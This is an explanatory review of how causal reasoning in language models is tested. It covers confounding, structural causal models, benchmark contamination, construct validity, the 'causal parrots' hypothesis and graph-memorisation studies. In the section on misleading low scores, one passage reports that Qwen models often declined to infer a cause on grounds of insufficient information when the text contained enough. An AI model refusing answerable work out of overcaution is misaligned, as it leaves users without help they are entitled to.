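# Evaluating causal reasoning in language models: what counts as causal competence and how to measure it

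## What a test of causal reasoning has to separate

Causal reasoning means working out what brings about what, such as whether a drug cures an illness, how a tax would affect prices, or whether a patient who died would have lived under other care. It differs from prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Large language models answer many causal questions correctly, and researchers have written a lot of benchmarks (sets of questions with scored answers) to measure this ability. The scores are hard to interpret because a model can reach a correct answer in several ways. It may have seen the answer in its training text, picked it up from the wording of the question, or inferred it from the facts given, and only inference helps with a problem that nobody has written about yet.

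### A treatment that looks harmful and helps

A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same illness, half of them severe cases. Its doctors give a treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe cases recover 50% of the time with the treatment and 40% without it. Mild cases recover 90% of the time with it and 80% without.

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
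|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups, yet treated patients recover less often overall than untreated ones, 58% against 72%. This happens because most treated patients were severe cases to begin with, and severe cases do worse with or without treatment. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and recovery that makes the two correlate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

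The hospital's manager wants to know how a treatment policy would affect recovery. If the doctors treated everyone, the severe half would recover at 50% and the mild half at 90%, or 70% overall. If they treated no one, the rates would be 40% and 80%, or 60% overall. So the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, even though the raw comparison shows a rate fourteen points lower among treated patients.

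A *structural causal model* (SCM) makes this exact. It has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes plus noise, the noise standing for everything the model leaves out. Write Z = 1 for a severe case, X = 1 for treatment and Y = 1 for recovery, and let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Then these three equations reproduce the hospital:

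- Z = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.8 + 0.1X − 0.4Z, otherwise 0

The model's *causal graph* keeps only the arrows from direct causes to effects: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. An *intervention*, written do(X = 1), replaces the equation for X with the constant 1, so treatment no longer depends on severity. The other two equations are assumed to stay the same. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, an introduction for statisticians, point out that this assumption can fail, for instance when giving a treatment also changes how patients report their health.

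Under the intervention, the chance of recovery is

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z),

which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 without. The raw recovery rate among the treated averages the same two numbers, 0.5 and 0.9, with different weights: 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of severe and mild cases among treated patients. That yields 0.58. The weights are the entire difference between observing who took the treatment and giving it.

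### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts these questions into three levels, known as the *causal hierarchy*. Association concerns what we can infer from one observation about another, such as how often treated patients recover (58%). Intervention concerns what an action would do, such as how many patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone (70%). A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

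The figures in the table do not determine whether a severely ill patient who went untreated and stayed ill would have recovered with treatment. In the SCM above, severe cases recover without treatment if U₃ is below 0.4 and with treatment if it is below 0.5. This patient's U₃ was therefore at least 0.4, and treatment would have helped only if it was below 0.5, a chance of one in six. In a different model, treatment could cure half of all severe cases, all of them patients who would otherwise have stayed ill, and prevent recovery in the 40% who would have recovered on their own. Every figure in the table would stay the same, but the chance that treatment would have helped this patient would be five in six. Even a perfect randomised trial cannot distinguish the two models, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. Wang and colleagues make the general point that counterfactuals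 depend on how a person's two possible outcomes are related, which no data reveal.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for almost every SCM, complete information at one of the three levels is not enough to answer every question at the levels above it. Its medical example reverses the pattern in the hospital example. Among people who take a drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, but survival would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were.

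So a causal answer needs assumptions as well as data. *Identification* means showing that a causal quantity follows from the data and assumptions, and by which formula. It succeeds in the hospital example because severity was recorded and came before the treatment. The right comparison changes if every number in the table stays the same but Z now stands for "high blood pressure an hour after the dose". The treatment raises blood pressure, which hinders recovery, so comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would hide part of the harm. The raw comparison is now the right one, and it shows that the treatment lowers recovery by fourteen points. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, describe a textbook case of the same swap, with gender in place of severity, and stress that no statistical method can determine which of the two situations a dataset comes from, so that knowledge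 has to come from outside the data.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives the rule for when adjusting for a single variable Z is safe. Z must not be an effect of the treatment, and it must block every path in the graph that ends with an arrow into the treatment (a "back-door" path). Severity meets both conditions, but blood pressure after the dose fails the first because the treatment affects it.

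Adjusting for a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes, can bias an analysis even when the variable looks sensible to hold constant. Selecting on a collider's value can make independent causes correlate. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently, but once someone reports that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells you the second was tails. In the hospital, attendance at a follow-up clinic could be a collider. If side effects of the treatment and failure to recover both send patients back to the clinic, a study of clinic visitors will find a link between treatment and recovery that partly reflects who turned up.

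### The same question, asked four ways

A tester can use different formats to check whether a model can handle the hospital problem, and the choice of format matters more than it may seem.

The simplest test is to ask about a familiar drug, such as whether aspirin relieves headaches. To answer, a model needs only *causal knowledge*, meaning facts about what causes what that it can recall from its training text. Adding the hospital's table to the question changes little, because recall and calculation both lead to "yes" and the tester cannot tell which one produced the answer. But some questions about familiar subjects require more than recall. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, distinguish general relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from questions about a particular case, such as whether smoking caused one patient's cancer,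 which no textbook answers.

The tester can invent a drug, say Torvexil, and supply the recovery rates. No training text covers Torvexil, so the model has to use *causal inference*, deriving the conclusion from what the question states. If the question also lists the causal arrows, which show which variables affect which, the test is closed, meaning that the question contains everything needed to answer it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 such questions, in this way. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a thesis that includes CLadder, describes the aim as "pure reasoning tasks independent of empirical knowledge". If the tester leaves the arrows out, the model must supply them, which it can do only because it has read that doctors treat sicker patients more often.

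A third format is a data file with one row per patient. The recovery rates are not given, so the model has to decide which columns to adjust for, write the code and report how certain the result is. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the ten-point effect runs from about 4 to 16 points. With 200, it runs from about −4 to 24, so even a faultless analysis can fail to establish the direction of the effect. Much of the causal information is in the column names. The names "severity_at_admission" and "bp_after_dose" call for opposite analyses of the same numbers. If the columns are named v1, v2 and v3, the question can't be answered, and a model that answers it anyway has made a mistake even if its answer matches the key.

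Finally, the model can run the experiment. If it assigns treatment by coin toss, both arms get roughly the same mix of severe and mild cases, and the results show the 70% and 60% directly, even if nobody measured severity. This tests experimental design. The model has to notice that it can randomise, and it has to use enough patients (around 350 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference). If it lets the doctors keep choosing whom to treat, it will get 58% and 72% again, even with a lot of data.

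A model can do well in one of these formats and badly in another without contradiction. Recall is a legitimate part of causal reasoning. An epidemiologist who decides to adjust for severity but not for blood pressure draws on years of reading, and Pearce and Lawlor treat such background knowledge as an indispensable part of the method. However, recall cannot replace the step from a particular set of assumptions to a conclusion. Tests that remove all background knowledge isolate that step well, but they leave out the choice of assumptions, which is often where analyses go wrong in practice.

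### How answers leak

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, their source or similar items in a model's training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the ways copied items get in: web pages that quote a benchmark, synthetic training data built from its problems, and public datasets that include the test portion. The models' developers searched their training data for runs of eight consecutive words or word fragments that also occur in a benchmark. They then removed the closest matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Although they describe contamination as rare in their corpus, they removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents, and most of these matches were near-exact copies.

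A search of this kind finds copied strings, but a paraphrase of the hospital problem or a forum discussion of its solution may share no eight-word run with the original and still lead a model to the answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for counting such material as contamination too, along with fragments of solutions and text generated by another model after it was exposed to the test.

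A new question can still have an answer that appears in a model's training data. If someone writes fresh questions about a well-known medical causal graph, a model trained on the medical paper can recall the answer instead of inferring it. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), which used language models to help reconstruct causal graphs, reports an audit for this problem, carried out after peer reviewers raised it. The audit considered separately whether a model could recognise a famous benchmark graph and whether the variable descriptions written for the study revealed which variables cause which. Another language model did the auditing, so the results amount to an informed opinion, a limitation stated in the paper. Recognising a graph from training data and reading the answer from a careless description can both inflate a score, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

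In *procedural generation*, a program writes both questions and answers from a formal model. Pearl sketched the idea as a guessing game in which a challenger picks an SCM, describes the story to an analyst, and checks the analyst's guess against a randomised trial simulated on the SCM. The challenger can produce endless new items with an exact answer key, but a model can still exploit patterns in the generated items. Suppose every story with a third variable contains a reversal like the hospital's. Then giving the opposite of the raw comparison is always right, and a model that has seen a few hundred items can learn this rule without learning anything about confounders.

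Training on near-copies appears to have roughly this effect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers gave models further training on rewordings of benchmark items. Scores also rose on items from the same benchmark that had no rewording in the training set, but not on related benchmarks. It is unclear whether the large gains that models make after training on SCM-generated questions are of this kind. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites one study that found such gains but did not check what the models had learned.

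The reversal rule is an example of a *shortcut*, a surface feature that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. A model can use shortcuts even when the test is uncontaminated. In multiple-choice questions, it can sometimes find the answer by picking the option worded most like the question. In stories, the event that comes first is usually the cause. A model that infers causation too readily will look competent on a benchmark where most answers are "yes", and Zhao and colleagues report this tendency in several of OpenAI's GPT models.

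The hospital example also allows a shortcut. The effect is ten points among both severe and mild cases, so any weighting of the two groups gives ten, and a model that ignores P(z) still gets the right answer. The shortcut fails if recovery among treated severe cases is raised to 70% and severe cases make up only 20% of patients. The correct effect is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points, while a plain average of the two groups gives 20.

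Low scores can also mislead. A model may choose the right formula but multiply incorrectly, or reach the right number but give it in a format the scoring program rejects. Zhao and colleagues also cite work finding that Alibaba's Qwen models often declined to infer a cause, citing insufficient information, when the text contained enough. They suggest that later training towards cautious answers may be responsible, in which case the refusals would reflect caution more than poor reasoning.

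### Whether the score means what its name suggests

*Construct validity*, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined it across 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined the ability they claimed to measure, but nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and reviewers agreed only moderately on a double-checked sample. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall conclusion that benchmark validity is poorly supported, which would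 hold even with a fair amount of error.

Some of the review's advice applies directly to causal tests. When a task needs background knowledge it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score. In the hospital example, a tester would first ask the model whether doctors treat severe cases more often. A model that gets this wrong and then adjusts for the wrong variable lacks medical knowledge, but its inference may be sound. They also recommend keeping some items secret, checking whether source material appears in common training data, and analysing whether errors come from the ability being tested or from something else, such as the answer format.

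Researchers disagree about what would establish a test's validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from the philosophy of psychology. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid if the ability exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in scores. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the particular conclusions people draw from a score. On Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 nomological account, an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other abilities and to tasks, and a test is valid to the extent that its scores match those relations.

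Freiesleben favours the network account over Borsboom's and the inferential account. Borsboom's account requires showing that something inside a language model is its reasoning ability, but research into models' inner workings has so far explained mostly narrow behaviours, such as how a model adds numbers. The inferential account offers little guidance on what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben proposes that researchers specify the network before writing any questions, then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check whether scores correlate where the network predicts they will and not elsewhere. If the results conflict with the network, researchers revise either the tests or the network.

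For causal competence, such a network might predict that models which handle Torvexil well also handle the data file well, and that both scores depend only weakly on how many drug facts a model can recall. But stronger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across a range of models, and weak correlations will be hard to find. This partly supports Borsboom's objection that correlations are not enough. Causal tests allow a more direct check. A tester can rename severity as blood pressure, leave every number unchanged, and see whether the model's answer changes from helpful to harmful, as it should. A model that gives the same answer to both versions is responding to something other than the causal structure, however well its score correlates with other scores.

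*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 39 datasets and tasks and judged that models could probably solve many of them by retrieving knowledge. A few had no connection with causality, such as one that asks whether "Ed remained to be convinced" implies that Ed was convinced. The review proposes four criteria for a benchmark. It should involve interventions or counterfactuals, not just correlation. It should be open-ended, without a fixed list of options. It should be scalable, so that testers can add factors one at a time. For example, a model that has learned a general method for the hospital problem should still solve it when age is added to severity as a second confounder. Finally, it should be non-retrievable, set in a fictional or uninformative context so that models can't look up the answer.

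Yang and colleagues call these criteria desirable but don't say that all are necessary. That seems right, especially for the requirement that nothing be retrievable. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out even the Torvexil question whenever the tester leaves out the causal arrows, because a model can only supply them from what it has read about doctors and patients.

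## The argument that language models only recite causal facts

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models are not causal, and that a model which answers a causal question correctly is repeating a causal fact from its training text. Others had suspected this, and the paper turned the suspicion into a formal hypothesis. Its title adapts "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for models that produce fluent text by statistical imitation. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites the hypothesis alongside a new argument that language models cannot reliably tell similar causal graphs apart.

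### From the hierarchy theorem to the meta SCM

The argument begins with the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues showed that data at one level of the hierarchy generally can't settle questions at the next, which they sum up in an old adage, "no causes-in, no causes-out". If a language model's training text is observational data, then neither more text nor a larger model will be enough for it to learn what an intervention would do. Yet models answer many causal questions correctly, and Zečević and colleagues want to explain how.

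Zečević and colleagues note that the theorem applies to a learner with no causal assumptions, but text can state those assumptions outright. In their example, one way to learn that altitude affects temperature is to collect readings from many cities and mountains, then run an algorithm that infers the direction of causation from the shape of the data. Another is to read on Wikipedia that it gets colder higher up. Both the data and the sentence reflect the same physical mechanism, but they regard only the first way of learning as a candidate for understanding. A model that learns the second way also picks up false statements, which would explain why it is right on some questions and wrong on others.

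To make this precise they define a *meta SCM*, a model whose variables are themselves causal facts about another model. Formally, M₂ is meta with respect to M₁ if the observational distribution of M₂ answers questions about interventions in M₁. They illustrate this with a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth raises both. In their simplified version, three fair coins stand for wealth, a taste for chocolate and scientific luck. A country eats a lot of chocolate (X = 1) if the wealth and taste coins both land heads, and has many laureates (Y = 1) if the wealth and luck coins do. This gives

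P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1/2, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1) = 1/4.

Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, but making a country eat a lot of chocolate leaves its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. The meta SCM has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the first model. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes. If they also know that a quarter of all countries have many laureates, they can give the right answer for the intervention.

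Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the causal fact appeared in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error.

The conjecture goes further than the definition of a meta SCM, which explains how causal information gets into text but leaves open what a learner does with it. A sentence stating that Torvexil cures patients makes a text "meta" to the hospital, but so does a table of raw trial results from which nobody has yet drawn a conclusion. A learner can repeat the sentence, but it has to work out for itself what the table shows.

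### Results on early models

Zečević and colleagues say that proving the conjecture would take three steps: finding the meta SCM behind the training data, showing that the causal facts are the answers that minimize training error, and showing that models do give those facts as answers. They consider the first two practically infeasible and test only the third. This is a weak test, because a model that reasoned its way to the facts would give the same answers.

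"Causal Parrots" tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. One set of 36 questions covered everyday physics, such as what we can tell about a table if a ball rolls off it. Another 20 questions covered causal chains ("If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?") with up to ten variables, sometimes in shuffled order. Another 15 replaced the letters with words, some real ("poles melting") and some invented ("Quab", "Blaong"). The researchers also repeated the chain questions with worked examples in the prompt, and reported the best result for each model.

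| | Physics | Letter chains | Letter chains with examples | Word chains | Word chains with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 75% | 47% | 60% |
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 80% | 27% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | not reported | 87% | 100% |

Some of the gains from worked examples are spurious. Answering "yes" every time scores 75% on the letter chains, and with certain prompts Luminous and OPT gave the same answer to every question. GPT-4's scores on physics and letter chains may reflect contamination, since an earlier version of the paper was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4. Zečević and colleagues raise this possibility but had no way to check it.

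Their least discussed result is the hardest for the conjecture to explain. Without any worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented words such as "Quab", which have no known causal facts to recall. Six yes/no questions are weak evidence, because random guessing would get them all right one time in 64. But if the result is real, GPT-4 combined the statements in the prompt instead of recalling a fact about the words.

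The next experiment required only recall. The researchers took six small causal graphs and asked about every pair of variables in both directions, using five wordings (later studies added tests of whether models had memorised such graphs). For altitude and temperature, the paper's main example, GPT-3's average scores match those it would get by giving the correct graph under one wording and no arrow under the other four. On a five-variable graph about lung cancer, the average number of missing, extra or reversed arrows ranged from 7.0 for GPT-3 to 13.2 for OPT. The standard version of that graph has four arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have only four errors.

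Finally, they built a program that answered causal questions by looking up stored sentences. They took 16,567 cause-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations, and wrote each pair out as sentences in both directions. The program compared every candidate arrow with these sentences, using numerical representations of their meaning from an OpenAI model, and copied the label of the closest match. It did about as well as asking GPT-3 directly. It found the arrow from smoking to cancer under all five wordings of the question, but it sometimes matched a question to a sentence with cause and effect reversed. This result fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 was also doing a lookup.

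Zečević and colleagues call their results favourable but not definitive, and concede that the models made too many errors even for systems that only recite facts. Their hypothesis is compatible with nearly any score on familiar facts, because right answers can be attributed to recitation and wrong ones to failed memorisation. The four models are also old and far weaker than current ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

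### Whether the theorem covers reports of experiments

The theorem concerns data from a system that nobody has intervened on, so it matters which system the data come from. Language models only observe in the sense that they receive their training text passively, but that text includes accounts of other people's interventions. If a journal reports that doctors assigned Torvexil by coin toss and that 70% of treated patients recovered against 60% of the rest, those figures are interventional data about the hospital, and they remain so for anyone who reads the report.

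Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply to an earlier version of the parrot argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They point out that text is full of interventions and their results, from scientific articles to accounts of someone debugging a program. The theorem limits what a model could learn about the process of writing, such as whether changing one article would change others, but it does not stop a model from learning about hospitals from reports of hospital trials.

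It still applies one level up, to counterfactuals about particular patients, which can't be answered from trial reports alone. But text can also supply some of the missing assumptions, because it contains statements about which variables affect which. Bareinboim and colleagues show that partial causal knowledge of this kind, expressed as a graph, can make higher-level questions answerable from lower-level data.

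This weakens the case in Zečević and colleagues' conclusion, which gives three reasons for thinking that language models are not causal. The first is the theorem, but their own loophole gets around it. The second is that models learn from text and not from physical measurements, but text contains plenty of measurements. The third is that language models have no explicit structural equations. People don't consult explicit equations either when they reason about causes, and a network could represent the equations implicitly.

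The claim in the paper's title that language models "are not causal" is also in tension with one of its definitions. Zečević and colleagues call a model causal *with respect to a query* if it answers the query with the right interventional fact, regardless of where the fact came from. By that standard, GPT-3 was causal with respect to altitude and temperature whenever it got the arrow right. The title and the definition are compatible only if "causal" means something more general in the title, and the paper does qualify its claim in this way: models cannot be causal "up to answering some subset of causal questions right".

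The dispute is then about the size and origin of that subset. A model might answer only the questions whose answers someone has written down, or it might have a method that extends to new ones. In an appendix, Zečević and colleagues frame this as the difference between knowing causality and understanding it, and allow that outputs alone might not reveal which a model has. That is right for questions with published answers, but answers to new questions can reveal the difference, because a model that has only stored answers will eventually lack one.

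### What high scores on the Tübingen pairs show

Around the same time, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did very well on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables where the task is to say which one causes the other. Joris Mooij and colleagues assembled the collection to test algorithms that infer causal direction from measurements, but the language models were given only the names of the variables.

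Zečević and colleagues object that high accuracy on this task does not demonstrate causal inference, since the models never used the data. They are right, because a model that picks "altitude" over "temperature" as the cause from the names alone demonstrates background knowledge.

They go on to argue that the scores do not even show causal knowledge, because some answers in the key are educated guesses. Mooij and colleagues themselves decline to guarantee that every answer is correct. This second objection is weaker, because random errors in the key would lower a knowledgeable model's score. They could inflate a score only if the model had read the key or shared its writers' guesses. Either is possible, but someone would have to show that it happened.

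Zečević and colleagues cite the pairing of the week of measurement with the protein content of cows' milk to show how meaningless a good score can be. The pair is odd because nobody can intervene on what week it is. But the milk's protein content clearly cannot affect the week, so a model that gets this right has shown some grasp of which causal direction is possible.

### Learning from other people's experiments

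To see whether passive training can produce causal learning, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent purely by imitation. The agent watched an expert work with systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed between episodes. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to choose the action that would raise a target variable the most. In every training episode, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems where changing D was the main way to influence E.

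The agent ran its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of four simpler strategies. Two of these strategies used correlations, and two used rules of thumb such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. Agents that could only watch the variables during the first phase did much worse. So the agent had learned a procedure for finding causes and could apply it to a link that never appeared in its training data.

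That agent was not a language model, but the same researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. It played a game in which one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward, and it could change an object's features to find out which. Its prompt contained four example games in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla succeeded when the third feature earned the reward, but only if the examples came with explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

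Zečević and colleagues had warned that worked examples make it hard to distinguish understanding from imitation. The held-out feature partly addresses this concern, since copying the answers in the examples would lead to the wrong choice. But the examples supplied the experimental procedure, always testing colour, then shape, then texture. The researchers also picked the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition. Chinchilla interpreted a new result correctly but did not have to design the experiment. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

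*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) tests the parrot hypothesis more directly. Butkus and Kriegeskorte generated 59,049 four-variable structural causal models (SCMs) and described them in a simple artificial language. Some strings gave noisy data from interventions on a particular SCM, and others gave worked answers to counterfactual questions about it. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these strings. For 1,000 of the SCMs, the training strings included the intervention data but no counterfactual answers.

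The network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016 on quantities ranging from −10 to 10. A baseline that always gave the average answer had an average error of 2.237. The network could not have recited these answers, because they were not in its training text. The researchers could also read many of the SCM's coefficients from the network's internal activations. In one example, they altered the activations to add a causal link that the SCM lacked, and the network's predictions moved to the values implied by the altered SCM.

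These results don't violate the hierarchy theorem, because the training text supplied the missing assumptions. Every system was linear with the same simple kind of noise, and the network had seen worked counterfactuals for 58,049 other systems. The experiment refutes the general claim that a system trained to predict text can only repeat the causal facts stated in that text. But it used a toy language with four variables, so it can't settle whether models trained on ordinary, messy text also go beyond the facts stated in it.

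### Following rules in invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, challenged the broader claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns of text. They gave GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model (with and without its reasoning mode) the rules of invented languages but no example outputs. They designed the task so that correct outputs would look nothing like ordinary text.

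In one task, the prompt listed rare pairs of letters. These pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output when it was asked to write an ordinary English story, and 57% when the prompt presented them as the building blocks of a new language. Merely seeing the pairs therefore doesn't explain their use. The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which the prompt and the correct answer shared no characters. Qwen in reasoning mode scored a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer (1 would be a perfect match) and was sometimes exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

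Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. The results count against the strong form of the stochastic parrot claim, at least for the better models. They bear only indirectly on the causal parrot claim, because the tasks involve no causes and the researchers explicitly do not claim to have shown reasoning. To answer questions about Torvexil from the stated assumptions, a model must be able to follow stated rules even when familiar text favours a different answer, but a model with that ability could still adjust for the wrong variable.

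### What would count against the hypothesis

In the version of the hypothesis worth testing, stated by Zečević and colleagues, a model can answer a causal question correctly only if the particular fact appeared in its training data. A broader version would also count applying a learned method as reciting. Textbooks explain how to adjust for a confounder, so a defender of the hypothesis could say that a model which applies the method to new numbers is reciting the textbook. By that definition a statistics student is also reciting, and no test result could refute the hypothesis.

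That version predicts that accuracy will depend on how often the training text states a fact, and will fall to chance for facts the text never states. Researchers can check this using models with searchable training data. They would need many questions about invented variables, with correct answers varied enough that a model could not score well through shortcuts. Consistently high accuracy on such questions would count against the hypothesis.

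Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the model lacked the information needed to answer correctly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined CLadder questions in which the evidence given contradicts common sense. Models answered these yes/no questions correctly about half the time, yet a simple classifier could read the correct answer from their internal activations about 97% of the time. However, the models may not use the information that the classifier extracts.

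The strongest evidence would come from repeating Butkus and Kriegeskorte's intervention on a large language model trained on ordinary text. Researchers could alter its internal representation of a single causal link, such as the one from severity to treatment in the hospital example. If the language model stored its answers separately, its answers to other questions should stay the same. If it computed them from a causal model, every answer that depends on that link should change by the amount the altered causal model implies.

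## Rebuilding published causal graphs

In a common test of causal reasoning, a language model has to reconstruct a causal graph that experts have published. The model is given the names of the variables, sometimes with data, and has to work out which variables directly cause which. Researchers call this task *causal discovery*. The objection that models only recite causal facts applies especially to this task, because many of the correct graphs have been public for decades.

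The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's arrows that are in the expert graph) with recall (the share of the expert graph's arrows that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A small graph called Cancer has four arrows, from pollution and smoking to lung cancer, and from lung cancer to breathlessness and an abnormal X-ray. A model that draws all four and adds an arrow from smoking to breathlessness has a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. The extra arrow counts as an error even though smoking does cause breathlessness, because in this graph it does so only through cancer. F1 therefore depends on agreement with the graph about which causes are direct, and a model can identify many real causal relationships and still score badly.

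Statistical algorithms for causal discovery use only the data, which often isn't enough to determine the direction of an arrow. When the variables are named "smoking" and "lung cancer", the direction is obvious. But a model that does well from names alone may have memorized the published graph, or it may be inferring the graph from general knowledge about the variables.

### Testing whether a model remembers the graph

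Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tried to detect the first possibility. They looked at graphs from BNLearn, a public collection that researchers have used for decades to test discovery algorithms. They gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset and part of its graph, and asked for the rest:

- In the node test, the model got some of the variables and had to list the others.
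- In the edge test, it got all of the variables and some of the arrows, and had to supply the missing arrows.
- In the subgraph test, it got some of the variables and the arrows between them, and had to complete both.

They ran each test with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the relevant part filled in. The table gives some of the F1 scores, with the four newer graphs (described below) at the bottom.

| Graph | Node test, only the dataset's name given | Edge test, no arrows given | Subgraph test, arrows, half the variables given |
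|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| COVID-19, respiratory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| COVID-19, complications | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Swedish buses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column has the most convincing evidence of memorisation. Given only the name Alarm, GPT-4 listed the 37 variables of a patient-monitoring network with an F1 of 1.00. Nobody could guess that list from the name, so GPT-4's training data must have included a description of the dataset.

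Srivastava and colleagues also count the perfect edge-test scores as signs of memorisation, but this evidence is much weaker. The edge test gives the model all the variables and no arrows, so it is the discovery task with the dataset's name added. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could draw the Cancer graph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's o3 recovered Asia, a graph about causes of breathlessness, without error from the variable names alone, from the descriptions alone, and with the variables in scrambled order. Eight other models also made no errors on Asia when given the full information. Either memorising the graph or knowing some medicine would produce these results.

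A model can remember a graph's variables without remembering its arrows. GPT-4 listed Alarm's variables perfectly but scored only 0.49 on its arrows. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) had found a similar gap in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a graph's web address and the title of the paper that introduced it, then asked first for the variables and then for the arrows. For Alarm, GPT-4 produced the correct number of variables, 37, which included 86% of the true ones. It then drew about 42 arrows, compared with 46 in the real graph, and made 60 errors (counting a reversed arrow as two). A graph with no arrows would have had 46 errors. These figures imply that only about 14 of GPT-4's arrows were right.

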